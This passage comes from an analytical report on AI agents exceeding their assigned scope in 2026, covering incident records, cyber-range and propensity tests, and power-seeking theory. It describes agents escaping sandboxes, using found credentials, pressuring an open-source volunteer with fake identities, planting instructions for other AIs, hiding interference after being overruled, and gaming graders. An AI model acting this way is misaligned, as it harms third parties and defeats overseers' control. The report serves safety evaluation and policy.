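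According to press reports in mid-September, however, OpenAI had found roughly two dozen cases, more than it had published a month later. The two figures are compatible if OpenAI was still investigating some cases or had judged them too minor to publish. They may also differ in what counts as one case. The Hugging Face attack involved hundreds of agents, several companies and two models, so it could reasonably count as one case or many.

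Larger numbers in the press measure something other than cases. For example, TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports how many organisations OpenAI had notified of "misaligned agent activity" by 26 September. A single case can produce dozens of notifications, so this doesn't mean there were more than 100 cases. The 19 published cases are the most reliable count for regulation, and they are best read as a minimum.

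### Testing, internal use and customer deployment

Most of the well-documented cases come from testing, where developers remove safeguards and assign difficult or hostile tasks. Fewer come from developers' internal use. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* reports that on 20 July OpenAI described a pre-release model that had escaped a sandbox and posted to the software-hosting site GitHub. OpenAI paused the model's internal use while it built new safeguards. The blog thezvi praised the pause and OpenAI's detailed explanation, but said extra controls do not fix the fundamental problem of a model circumventing its instructions to finish a task.

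The evidence from customers is weaker. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) records complaints by several developers that GPT-5.6 deleted their files, and in some cases entire databases, without authorisation. The entry is an AI-generated summary of press reports, so it is better evidence that users complained than of why the deletions happened. The agents presumably already had permission to change the files, so they went beyond what their users had asked for without needing new access.

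The table sorts the main cases by setting and by the kinds of scope expansion defined at the start.

| Case | Setting | Kind of scope expansion | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Testing | Access nobody granted; influence over resources | Hugging Face, within five days |
| Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and Anthropic's research model | Testing | Access nobody granted | Anthropic, after up to three months |
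| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Testing | Access nobody granted | Anthropic, after about seven months |
| Posts to GitHub | Internal use | Access nobody granted | OpenAI |
| False tip to the Philadelphia police | Testing or internal use | Granted tools used in an unforeseen way | Anthropic, after about two months |
| Deleted files and databases | Customer deployment | Granted tools used in an unforeseen way | The users |

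The Medicare breach is also a case of access that nobody granted. The wiki edits are harder to classify, because anyone may edit a wiki, but nobody had assigned the agents to do it.

Agents hardly gained any influence over people in these cases. The agent that published an attack on a software volunteer in February came closest. Agents did gain influence over resources, but in the unusual form of directing other agents, though no person had made them managers. On the message board at OpenAI, one agent took charge of much of the work and sent hundreds of assignments to others. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it issued about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some agents recruited other agents for experiments that were likely to ruin the recruits' chances of completing their own tasks.

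The two kinds of change that people cause, a deployer's new purpose and a user's bigger request, are missing altogether. They are surely common, but developers do not publish them as misbehaviour. The sources are also skewed. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 incidents, excluding tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, and 24 of them come from public documents. METR believes that most of those 24 took place during real use. Of the 24, 21 come from the documentation that Anthropic publishes with its models and three from a single OpenAI blog post. A developer that never looked for incidents, or never published them, would have no entries. The small number of cases from customers is therefore weak evidence that agents behave better when customers use them.

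### A survey of companies that use agents

In *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, Mascellino (2026) summarises a survey in which the research firm Enterprise Management Associates questioned 202 technology and security leaders at large organisations. Agents had acted outside their intended scope at 65% of the organisations, and 29% reported a measurable impact. Only about a third could detect and contain such an action automatically within minutes, while more than half needed hours and manual work.

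The 65% figure deserves some caution. EMA produced the report for Cequence Security, a security company with a commercial interest in the finding, and the report recommends the kinds of control that such companies sell. Even if the 202 respondents were a random sample, the sampling error would be about seven percentage points either way. The figure is also a share of organisations, so a company where an agent sent one stray email counts as much as a company where agents deleted a hundred databases. "Outside intended scope" can also cover much that is not overreach in the sense used here, such as an outsider hijacking an agent or an employee asking it for too much.

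The survey could also undercount these incidents. About 47% of respondents had no reliable inventory of their agents, and about 46% could not easily produce a full record of what a given agent had done in the past 30 days. Companies in that position will miss some incidents, as Anthropic did with far better records. The survey is good evidence that many companies believe their agents have strayed, but not of how often agents do so or how much harm they cause.

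About 94% of respondents were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, yet only 32.7% gave agents the minimum. Most of these companies therefore probably gave agents more access than their assigned roles required.

### Did the agents overreach, or did people misconfigure the tests?

In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model does not act as its developers want. It had good reason to, because Claude had been told something false about its surroundings, the prompts did not specify which systems were off limits, and the assigned task was to break into something. One contractor built all four exercises, so The Next Web treats the episode as a problem in the evaluation supply chain rather than four independent model failures.

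OpenAI's test had faults as well. ExploitGym's 898 tasks include 198 that no model has ever solved, and some of those may be impossible. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Staff had also seen the warnings and let testing continue. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the standing instructions and software of its commercial products, the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some cases. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* notes that both companies put much of the blame on operational mistakes and tasks that were too hard.

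By September, however, Anthropic had looked more closely and concluded that Claude had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on, and had been reckless about harm. Mythos 5 is the clearest example. Early in its run it wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then convinced itself that the internet was simulated. Anthropic showed the evidence from that run, one piece at a time, to fresh copies of the same model. The copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems, whereas the original had clearly said so only about 1% of the time. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge the possibility, but no less likely to go ahead. It gave up its original route only when a message stated outright that the host was on the public internet, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated way to publish the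 package.

Two other cases are difficult to explain by misconfiguration. AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and made no false statement about it, but the model still did things that nobody had authorised. At OpenAI, the boundary was in place, and agents broke it using a previously unknown flaw. Many of them stated in their reasoning that what they were doing was out of bounds.

The dispute is easier to settle if reaching the internet is considered separately from breaking into companies. In Anthropic's tests, people mistakenly gave Claude access to the whole internet, so it did not have to escape from anything. In OpenAI's test, the agents gained internet access themselves. In both cases, though, the agents were responsible for the break-ins that followed, because internet access does not give anyone permission to use a stranger's password. Opus 4.7 is a partial exception, because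 it assumed that a company with the right name was its target. It became much less likely to proceed when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack and the usual safeguards are running. Its tests partly support this. The cyber classifiers on one of its released models would have blocked all three of the July incidents, and the classifiers for its coding agents would have blocked two. However, a monitor that read the models' reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's assertions that everything was simulated led the monitor to the same conclusion.

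Misconfiguration is common in ordinary offices, so attributing an incident to it is also a poor reason to expect that deployed agents will stay within their scope. The old set-up note with the payroll password is one example, and the broad permissions that two-thirds of the companies in EMA's survey give their agents are another. If the office agent used that password, an administrator who forgot about it would share the blame, but the agent would still be in the payroll system, doing work that its provider never described.

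## What do tests of sandbox escape and overreach measure?

Providers choose a tier before an agent has done any work for a customer, so at that point they can learn about overreach only from tests. The two main kinds are capability tests, which measure whether a model can do something when a person tells it to, and propensity tests, which measure whether it does so without being told to.

For the office agent, a tester could build a mock company and leave an old payroll password in its shared files. In a capability test, the tester would tell the agent to get into the payroll system. In a propensity test, the tester would ask for a summary of a meeting where someone mentioned a salary, and see whether the agent logged in to check the figure.

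A regulator needs both results because either one alone is easy to misread. An agent that can log in to payroll might never do so unless told to, and one that leaves payroll alone might have failed to recognise the password, in which case the provider's next model could behave differently. *Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) warns that low failure rates are hard to interpret without evidence that the agent can do ordinary work, since a system that does nothing is safe "only in a trivial sense".

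### How quickly reach grows between models

Many capability tests use cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. The agent must get through the network to a goal, such as a protected piece of data. Until April 2026 no model had completed "The Last Ones", a 32-step AISI range. AISI then found that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16 steps on average. A newer version of Mythos Preview, which AISI tested soon afterwards, completed the same range in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. Both networks were small and undefended, and the agents started with access to them.

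In December AISI published results for a much harder range called Zero Energy. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as a company network with a security design that had passed a review and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it on all 12 attempts. The fastest attempt took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, completed 11 runs before an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the Hugging Face break-in in July, failed every time.

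The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a set-up error gave the models a head start. As Thesis9 points out, the result does not show that anyone with the public version could break into a real company. But AISI switched off the safeguards for all three models, so that cannot explain why Sol failed where its successors succeeded. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now.

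Irregular, the contractor behind Anthropic's misconfigured exercises, found a similar jump using real software and hardware. Its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, gives success rates of 14% for Sol and 63% for GPT-6 Astra on easy challenges, and 17% and 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges at the top level, "Elite". Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, so the difficulty labels are only a rough guide.

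Replacing Sol with GPT-6 Astra would widen the office agent's reachable scope even if its description and permissions stayed the same.

Tests that directly measure escape and self-copying are rarer. In March 2026 AISI introduced SandboxEscapeBench, which it described as the first systematic benchmark of whether agents can break out of their sandboxes. AISI's RepliBench, from 2025, measures the abilities a model would need to copy itself to other machines without help, but it is now mainly of historical interest. Even the early SandboxEscapeBench results came out before any model had finished "The Last Ones".

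A capability score can also be too low, because testers limit how much compute an agent may use. AISI found that raising those limits changes both the measured capability and the apparent speed of progress. A score can be too high if a model cheats, because it may get credit for a task it could not do as intended. In July AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. This cheating is also evidence of propensity, since nobody told the models to do it.

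### AISI's 122 runs with live internet access

The unauthorised actions that AISI disclosed in August occurred during a capability test. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), staff ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. The agents worked inside virtual machines that isolated them from AISI's other systems. AISI deliberately gave them access to the open internet, mainly to let them download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

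In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised actions directed at real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, which it defined as distinct actions "beyond the scope of the testing parameters". In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to press a volunteer into approving it, but the volunteer refused. Agents also sent harmful files to real people, planted instructions for other AI systems to find, and left public offers to work with other agents on the same challenge. No agent broke out of its sandbox, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

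Nobody had told the agents that these things were off limits. AISI had assumed that models with alignment training would not need to be told. The boundary was therefore mostly an unstated assumption of the testers, much like the office agent's assigned scope.

Ten runs in 122 is a rate of 8.2%. The Wilson method, a standard formula that works well for small counts, gives a 95% interval of about 4.5% to 14.4%. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because the interval assumes independent runs and these were not entirely independent. Most of the actions came from one sustained line of activity by a single agent, and later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

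The 8.2% is also an average over very different models, so a regulator would learn little from it about any particular one. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions. It overreached in 9 of its 43 runs, a rate of about 21%, with an interval of 11% to 35%. Sol overreached in one run of 35, and the other five models in none of their 44.

Mistakes in the set-up contributed to the overreach. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going out of bounds. But agents also overreached in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or exactly when the agents understood that their actions were real.

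### Giving agents a chance to overreach

AISI then built a propensity test from the incident. It used Petri, a tool in which language models simulate the agent's environment, so no action could reach a real system. The agent was given a difficult cyber task, earlier attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to be on by accident. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When AISI made the task description rule out the internet more explicitly, this fell to 2 of 500 runs.

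One clearer statement of scope removed nearly all of the attacks, which is encouraging for anyone who writes instructions for agents. GPT-6 Astra often asked the user for permission to take certain actions (81%), but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%). In some of those cases, its written reasoning identified the messages as automated.

Constantin (2026) reported a much higher figure at the end of September in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*. A propensity rate depends on what the testers count, and AISI may have counted a wider range of actions by then or used different scenarios.

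OpenAI's own tests, which it ran without the safeguards of its products, mostly favour the newer model.

| Test | What counts as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic review has just refused an action | Retrying it or getting around the review | 5% | 0% |
| A warning or access error blocks the task | Looking for a way around it | 64% | 19% |
| Very hard cyber tasks with a planted shortcut | Attacking the shortcut | 55.4% | 0% |
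| Office and browser tasks with unclear instructions | Any of several unintended outcomes, such as an unauthorised purchase | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Replayed coding tasks from OpenAI's staff | An action that a reasonable user would strongly object to | 0.135% | 0.063% |

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports the opposite ranking: GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than Sol did. Both findings can be right. OpenAI's training penalised cheating and unauthorised actions across many tasks, which may have taught the model to avoid obvious shortcuts without teaching it to recognise the limits of an exercise. A more capable model may also attempt long attacks that a weaker one would not find or would soon abandon, which would raise its measured propensity even if its inclinations had not changed.

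The replayed coding tasks are the closest of these tests to ordinary work. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its own staff, kept each conversation up to the last step, and had the new model redo that step while another model simulated the tools. A monitor graded what the model did. OpenAI counted 34 serious flags for GPT-6 Astra, or about one in 1,600 tasks, and 73 for Sol. In one case, a user asked GPT-6 Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice, and the model took a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages without the user's explicit permission. In another, it gave an hourly helper agent far broader permissions than the job required. GPT-6 Astra had fewer flags overall than Sol, but more for searching for credentials.

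These cases closely resemble the office agent in payroll, and nobody had designed the tasks to provoke them. If agents in an office carried out 1,000 similar tasks a day, a rate of one in 1,600 would mean one case every day or two. OpenAI advises against applying the rates directly to its customers, whose work differs from that of its staff.

### Case studies and gradual requests

Some researchers deliberately look for failures instead of sampling typical work. For *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, a study on Anthropic's research blog, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) invented workplaces where a failure would do harm, ran models through them with Petri, and adjusted the scenarios until something went wrong. They then ran each final scenario 20 times per model, with another model as judge. In the four case studies, agents secretly altered a colleague's experiment, helped to hide fraud,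 mislabelled records, and coached people to disclose confidential information.

In the first scenario, a manager at an AI company had overruled an agent's objection to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro then interfered without authorisation in 19 of 20 runs, and hid this in 11 of them. Most other models interfered less often and told the team. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 13 runs, GPT-5.5 in 7 and Claude Opus 4.7 in 2. An agent that openly blocks an experiment has still exceeded its assigned scope, but a manager who knows about the block can reverse it.

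The fraud scenario shows that overreach and obedience can both do harm. GPT-5.5, running on a company founder's laptop, usually carried out requests that helped the founder mislead investors. But in one run it found stronger evidence of fraud, sent facts from the founder's files to a lawyer and warned the investors, even though the founder had told it to stop. Some people would approve of that, but it was still scope expansion, because the agent used the founder's messaging accounts for a purpose the founder had not authorised.

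Lynch and colleagues caution against ranking models by these rates. With 20 runs, the interval for Opus 4.6 is about 43% to 82%. They also tailored the scenario to a few models, so a low rate for another model might only mean that they had not found the version that would make it fail. Their method is good at showing that a failure can happen, but it cannot show how often it happens in offices.

*Boiling the Frog* applies a different kind of pressure through 157 scripted conversations, in which an employee asks an agent for a series of harmless file edits and then, usually, for a risky one. The agent can list, read and write files in an isolated workspace. Bisconti and colleagues count a failure only if a file ends up in an unsafe state they specified beforehand, such as a weakened approval rule or a falsified training record, whatever the agent wrote in its reply. The failure rate across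 nine models was 44.4%. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate, at 20.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite the highest, at 92.9%. In scenarios about loss of control, the overall failure rate was 93.3%, and every model failed at least 70% of the time.

These figures measure whether agents comply when a user requests more, not whether they overreach. The employee asks for the risky edit, and the agent fails by complying. The benchmark is still relevant to use-based tiers because some of its scenarios come from the high-risk uses in the EU AI Act. Its results suggest that a person can lead many agents from harmless work into a listed use, one small request at a time, without much resistance.

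### What does a clean result prove?

Suppose a provider tests the office agent *n* times and it never overreaches. If the runs are independent and the true rate of overreach is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate compatible with the result at the usual 95% level is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. When *p* is small, solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

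| Clean runs | Highest rate still compatible with them |
|---|---|
| 20 | About 14% (3/*n* is slightly too high for so few runs) |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 20,000 | 0.015%, or 1 in about 6,700 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

To show that an agent overreaches less than once in 10,000 tasks, a provider needs about 30,000 test runs with no overreach. If one run fails, the requirement rises to about 47,000. Even at a rate of one in 10,000, a company whose agents carried out 1,000 tasks a day would see an overreach about every ten days.

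Few published tests come near these numbers. In the scenario with the overruled agent, ten of the twelve models never hid an intervention in 20 runs each, but any one of them could still do so up to 14% of the time. Pooling the 200 runs would lower that bound to 1.5%, but only for the average across the ten models.

OpenAI reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave GPT-6 Astra a data-labelling task in 20,000 runs and found no falsified labels, which puts the rate below about 1 in 6,700. The prompts in those runs explained the harm that false labels would do. In 10,000 other runs without that explanation, the model falsified labels 17 times. That rate, 0.17%, is more than ten times the upper bound from the first set of runs. Even a very large sample with no falsified labels covers only the situation tested, and a few sentences in the prompt can be enough to change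 that situation.

The formula also holds only if the tester notices every failure. If a monitor detects only half of them, the upper bound doubles to 6/*n*, and a provider would need 60,000 clean runs instead of 30,000.

Car engineers can generalise from a few crashes, instead of crashing 30,000 cars, because they understand how steel bends. Nobody yet has a comparable theory of when a language model will use a password it has found, so testers have to rely more on counting runs. This is a reason to ask for this kind of proof even if regulators do not demand it for other products. Repeated runs are also much cheaper than crashed cars. OpenAI's 54,218 replayed tasks show that tests of the necessary size are practical for a large developer, though a small company selling a meeting tool would find them harder to afford.

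### Models that recognise the test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Apollo found that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being under evaluation in its written reasoning in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and in 50.6% at the highest. Partly for this reason, Apollo does not regard the model's low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence either way. If a provider discarded 41% of its clean runs as suspect, it would need about 51,000 to be left with 30,000. It would still fail to discard runs in which the model recognised the test but didn't write that it had.

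Recognising a simulation can also make an agent's behaviour look worse, because an agent that believes its surroundings are fake may attack things it would leave alone in reality. GPT-6 Astra sometimes correctly spotted flaws in AISI's simulation, and AISI is still studying how far this affected its actions. Attacks made under this belief are still concerning, because the belief can be wrong, as it was when Mythos 5 convinced itself that the real internet was simulated.

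More realistic tests help somewhat. In OpenAI's replayed tasks, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 0.76% in the original work. A judge model mistook the simulated version for the real one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had shown awareness, GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. The comparison between the models therefore looks more reliable than either model's flag rate alone.

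Hiding a test from an agent may get harder. In April, AISI reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had worked out the institute's name and the likely identity of a staff member, despite AISI's initial countermeasures.

### Safeguards and tools that differ from real use

Most of these tests measure a model without the protections that surround it in a finished product. That makes sense for a capability test, because safeguards can fail and developers sometimes switch them off, but the results are less informative about what a customer will experience. In OpenAI's office tasks, Sol's rate of unintended outcomes fell from 18.8% to 8.0% when it received the standard instructions on when to ask for the user's approval. GPT-6 Astra's fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%. Protections also change between models, as capability does. According to OpenAI's *path to astra*, GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of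 requests in a set designed to trick models into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59% for Sol.

The agent's tools matter as much. Bisconti and colleagues divide an agent into the model, the environment it acts on, and the "harness", the software that controls which tools the model can use and carries out its requests. When they moved GPT-5.3 into a version of OpenAI's Codex harness, its failure rate was only 3.8%, but it also did less of the harmless work. Claude Haiku 4.5's failure rate rose from 20.5% in the original harness to 24.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Gemini remained highly vulnerable in two other harnesses. A model's score therefore does not necessarily apply to every product that uses it.

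The office agent's provider could address part of this by testing the finished product with its real instructions, tools and safeguards. The customer's environment is harder to reproduce in tests because, before release, the provider cannot know which systems customers will connect or what those customers' shared files will contain.

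## Do power-seeking arguments explain why agents overreach?

Providers can't test an agent in every setting where customers will use it, so it would help to know why agents overreach and whether the cause is likely to operate in untested settings. According to the best-known theory, which predates today's agents, capable agents have a reason to acquire power because power helps with nearly any goal. If the theory is right, regulators should expect overreach by default; otherwise, the 2026 incidents need another explanation and perhaps different remedies.

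### From basic drives to the loss of human control

Stephen Omohundro set out an early version of the power-seeking argument in *The basic AI drives* (2008). According to Gallow's summary in *Instrumental Divergence*, Omohundro thought an AI system would probably want to survive, preserve its desires, improve itself and acquire resources, whatever else it wanted. For example, a chess program and a payroll program have very different goals, but neither can achieve its goals after someone has switched it off.

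Nick Bostrom turned this into a general thesis, *instrumental convergence*, in *The superintelligent will* (2012). An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues as a means to something else. Bostrom argued that certain instrumental goals make success more likely for a wide range of final goals, in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He also defended the *orthogonality thesis*, that an agent's intelligence does not determine what it ultimately wants. If both theses are true, a very intelligent system need not have humane goals, and it may well seek resources whatever its goals are.

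Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, developed the worry into an argument with six premises about the period up to 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they would gain from power over people.
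2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would do so but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that together cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
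6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith put the overall probability at about 5% in 2021 and raised it to more than 10% a year later.

Instrumental convergence supports the third and fourth premises. Carlsmith treats it as an empirical claim that holds when a system is planning toward a problematic goal, power would promote that goal in its circumstances, and the system understands the world well enough to recognise this. The prediction could still fail because developers will penalise any power-seeking they see, so training might produce a planner that never considers power-seeking plans.

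Carlsmith's examples of power-seeking include breaking out of a contained environment, hacking, gaining unauthorised sources of information and coordinating illicitly with other AI systems. OpenAI's agents did all four in July 2026. The harm was far smaller than the last three premises describe, so the incident is evidence only for the earlier premises.

### What Turner's theorem proves

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, stated part of the argument mathematically. They consider an agent that moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each, a number set by the reward function *R*. An optimal agent makes the moves that earn the most total reward, where a discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

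Suppose that after the last meeting of the day, the office agent can either shut down or stay on. If it stays on, it can settle permanently into either sorting old notes or checking figures. The three end states have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order, and only the end state matters.

| Shut down | Sort notes | Check figures | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shut down |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shut down |
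| 2 | 3 | 1 | Stay on |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Stay on |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Stay on |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Stay on |

Staying on is best in four of the six cases because two of the three end states lie on that branch. If the agent had *n* possible jobs instead of two, staying on would be best in *n* out of every *n* + 1 cases.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state *s* as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many reward functions:

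POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V\**(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V\** is the total discounted reward that an optimal agent collects from *s* onward, and E is the average over reward functions. Subtracting *R*(*s*) excludes the reward for the agent's current state, and the fraction stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If each reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, shutting down has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number, and staying on has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

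The theorem compares two actions, *a* and *b*, that lead to parts of the environment the agent cannot reach any other way. Suppose the options after *a* contain a copy of the options after *b*, with the states relabelled. Then for any reward function *R*,

#{*R′* : only *a* is optimal} ≥ #{*R′* : only *b* is optimal},

where # means "the number of" and *R′* runs through every way of rearranging *R*'s rewards among the states. ("Only" here compares *a* with *b* and ignores other actions.) The proof works by swapping rewards. Whenever a rearrangement favours *b*, exchanging the rewards of the matching states produces one that favours *a*, so *a* can never lose the count. In the table, exchanging the rewards for shutting down and sorting notes turns the first row into the third.

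For shutdown, Turner and colleagues use a related result about agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time, which is why only end states count in the example. They also conjecture, without proof, that optimal agents that give enough weight to future reward will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They acknowledge that designers try to choose good reward functions, not random ones.

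They also acknowledge that trained systems are rarely optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) removed that limitation by showing that similar tendencies arise in any decision procedure that is "retargetable", which roughly means that changing its goal can redirect its choices toward the larger set of options.

### Does counting goals predict what an agent will do?

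In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) distinguishes three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but concern for other people and the law would keep Thorstad from robbing a bank even if there were no risk of being caught. The argument for catastrophe depends on the third claim, but the theorem comes closest to supporting the first.

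Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about a particular agent by rearranging its rewards. If someone would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, swapping the two values produces a robber. If blackmail and murder are added to the options, most rearrangements describe a criminal. But the longer list doesn't make the actual person any more likely to commit a crime. An agent's values come from its training, which the theorem does not model.

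In another objection, Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large, inescapable network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so by the same theorem most reward functions favour going there. If a defender replies that a sensible agent would see all those states as much the same, then counting states is not a good way to predict whether the agent will avoid shutdown either. This is a good argument against the counting method, but a weaker one against Omohundro's older intuition, since counting sheep is useless for nearly every task a developer would train an agent to do.

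Gallow argues that something can be valuable to have but not worth pursuing. For example, an agent that only wants to deliver milk as soon as possible would be foolish to stop and accumulate resources first. Gallow proves that if an agent's desires are random, it is equally likely to prefer either of two one-off actions. Instrumental reasoning adds only three biases: toward actions that leave less to chance, toward keeping one's present desires, and toward actions that allow more choices later. The last is close to Turner's result, but having more choices is not the same as having more resources or more control over people. Sharadin raises a more basic difficulty in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, that these arguments need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal.

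Carlsmith partly answers the point about what agents must give up to gain power. Few people devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. Gallow would object that what counts as a sacrifice depends on what the agent wants, so we can't assume that an agent with unknown desires would give up little to gain power. That's fair, but we know something about what training rewards in current agents. When one of OpenAI's agents found 14 working credentials in a public dataset, trying them hardly interfered with finishing its task. As models improve, more forgotten passwords become easy for them to find and use.

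*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) takes a middle position. Tarsney proves that an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose an option that keeps everything the alternative offers and adds something more. Such an agent may even accept some risk to get it. But most real choices open some possibilities and close off others, and ranking those options by power often requires knowing the agent's goals. The office agent that logs in to payroll gains information but risks having an administrator cut off its access. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence predicts more about agents that, unlike one that summarises meetings, have a good chance of near-absolute power.

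### From random goals to trained ones

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) try to extend the theorem to trained agents. Training rules out goals that would have led to different behaviour on the training tasks, but many others may remain. In the video game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the agent's behaviour fitted the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the end equally well. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

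Krakovna and Kramar call the goals consistent with an agent's behaviour in training the *training-compatible goal set*. They consider an agent that can either shut down or carry on in a new situation. The rewards for states it never saw in training can take any value, so one can rearrange them as Turner did without changing how the agent behaved in training. At least *n* out of every *n* + 1 goals in the set then favour carrying on, where *n* is the number of suitable states that the agent could keep returning to. With nine such states, at least 90% of the goals favour carrying on.

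The result depends on strong assumptions, which Krakovna and Kramar list. The agent must learn a goal, and that goal must be drawn at random from those compatible with its training. The agent must also put a high weight on the future and be unable to return from the new situation to any state it saw in training. Thorstad's objection applies to the random draw, because training may favour some compatible goals heavily over others. The last assumption does not fit most offices, since a payroll system consists of login screens, tables and error messages much like those in the agent's training. Krakovna and Kramar give a good reason not to assume that training removes the problem, but they do not give a way to estimate how often an office agent will overreach.

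Thorstad expects language models to generalise much better than a random draw would. OpenAI's GPT-4o said it would not give every living person tumours to cure cancer faster, and gave sensible moral reasons. But a model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how it will act over thousands of steps. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack found that agents recognised it as unethical and joined it anyway, although what they did still falls far short of the catastrophe that Thorstad doubts.

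### A more modest explanation

A simpler account is that training rewards agents for finishing tasks, and wider access sometimes helps them finish. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and a grader, usually automatic, scores the results. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat what scored well. If the model succeeded by breaking into a system, it becomes more likely to break in again. This is a form of *reward hacking*, which is scoring well in ways the designers did not intend.

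OpenAI found cases of this when it reviewed the training of the models behind the July attack. In one, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, though it could send inputs to the original and compare the outputs. It found a flaw that let it write files where the original was stored. This gave it access to the program, which it copied exactly, and the grader rewarded it.

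In another case, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time stamp on a practice social media site, but the site had no way to set the time. The agent discovered that its browser had full administrator rights, used them to give itself the same rights, and then changed the time. This is quite similar to the case of the office agent in payroll, where an everyday task also did not work as expected and the agent completed it in an unauthorised way.

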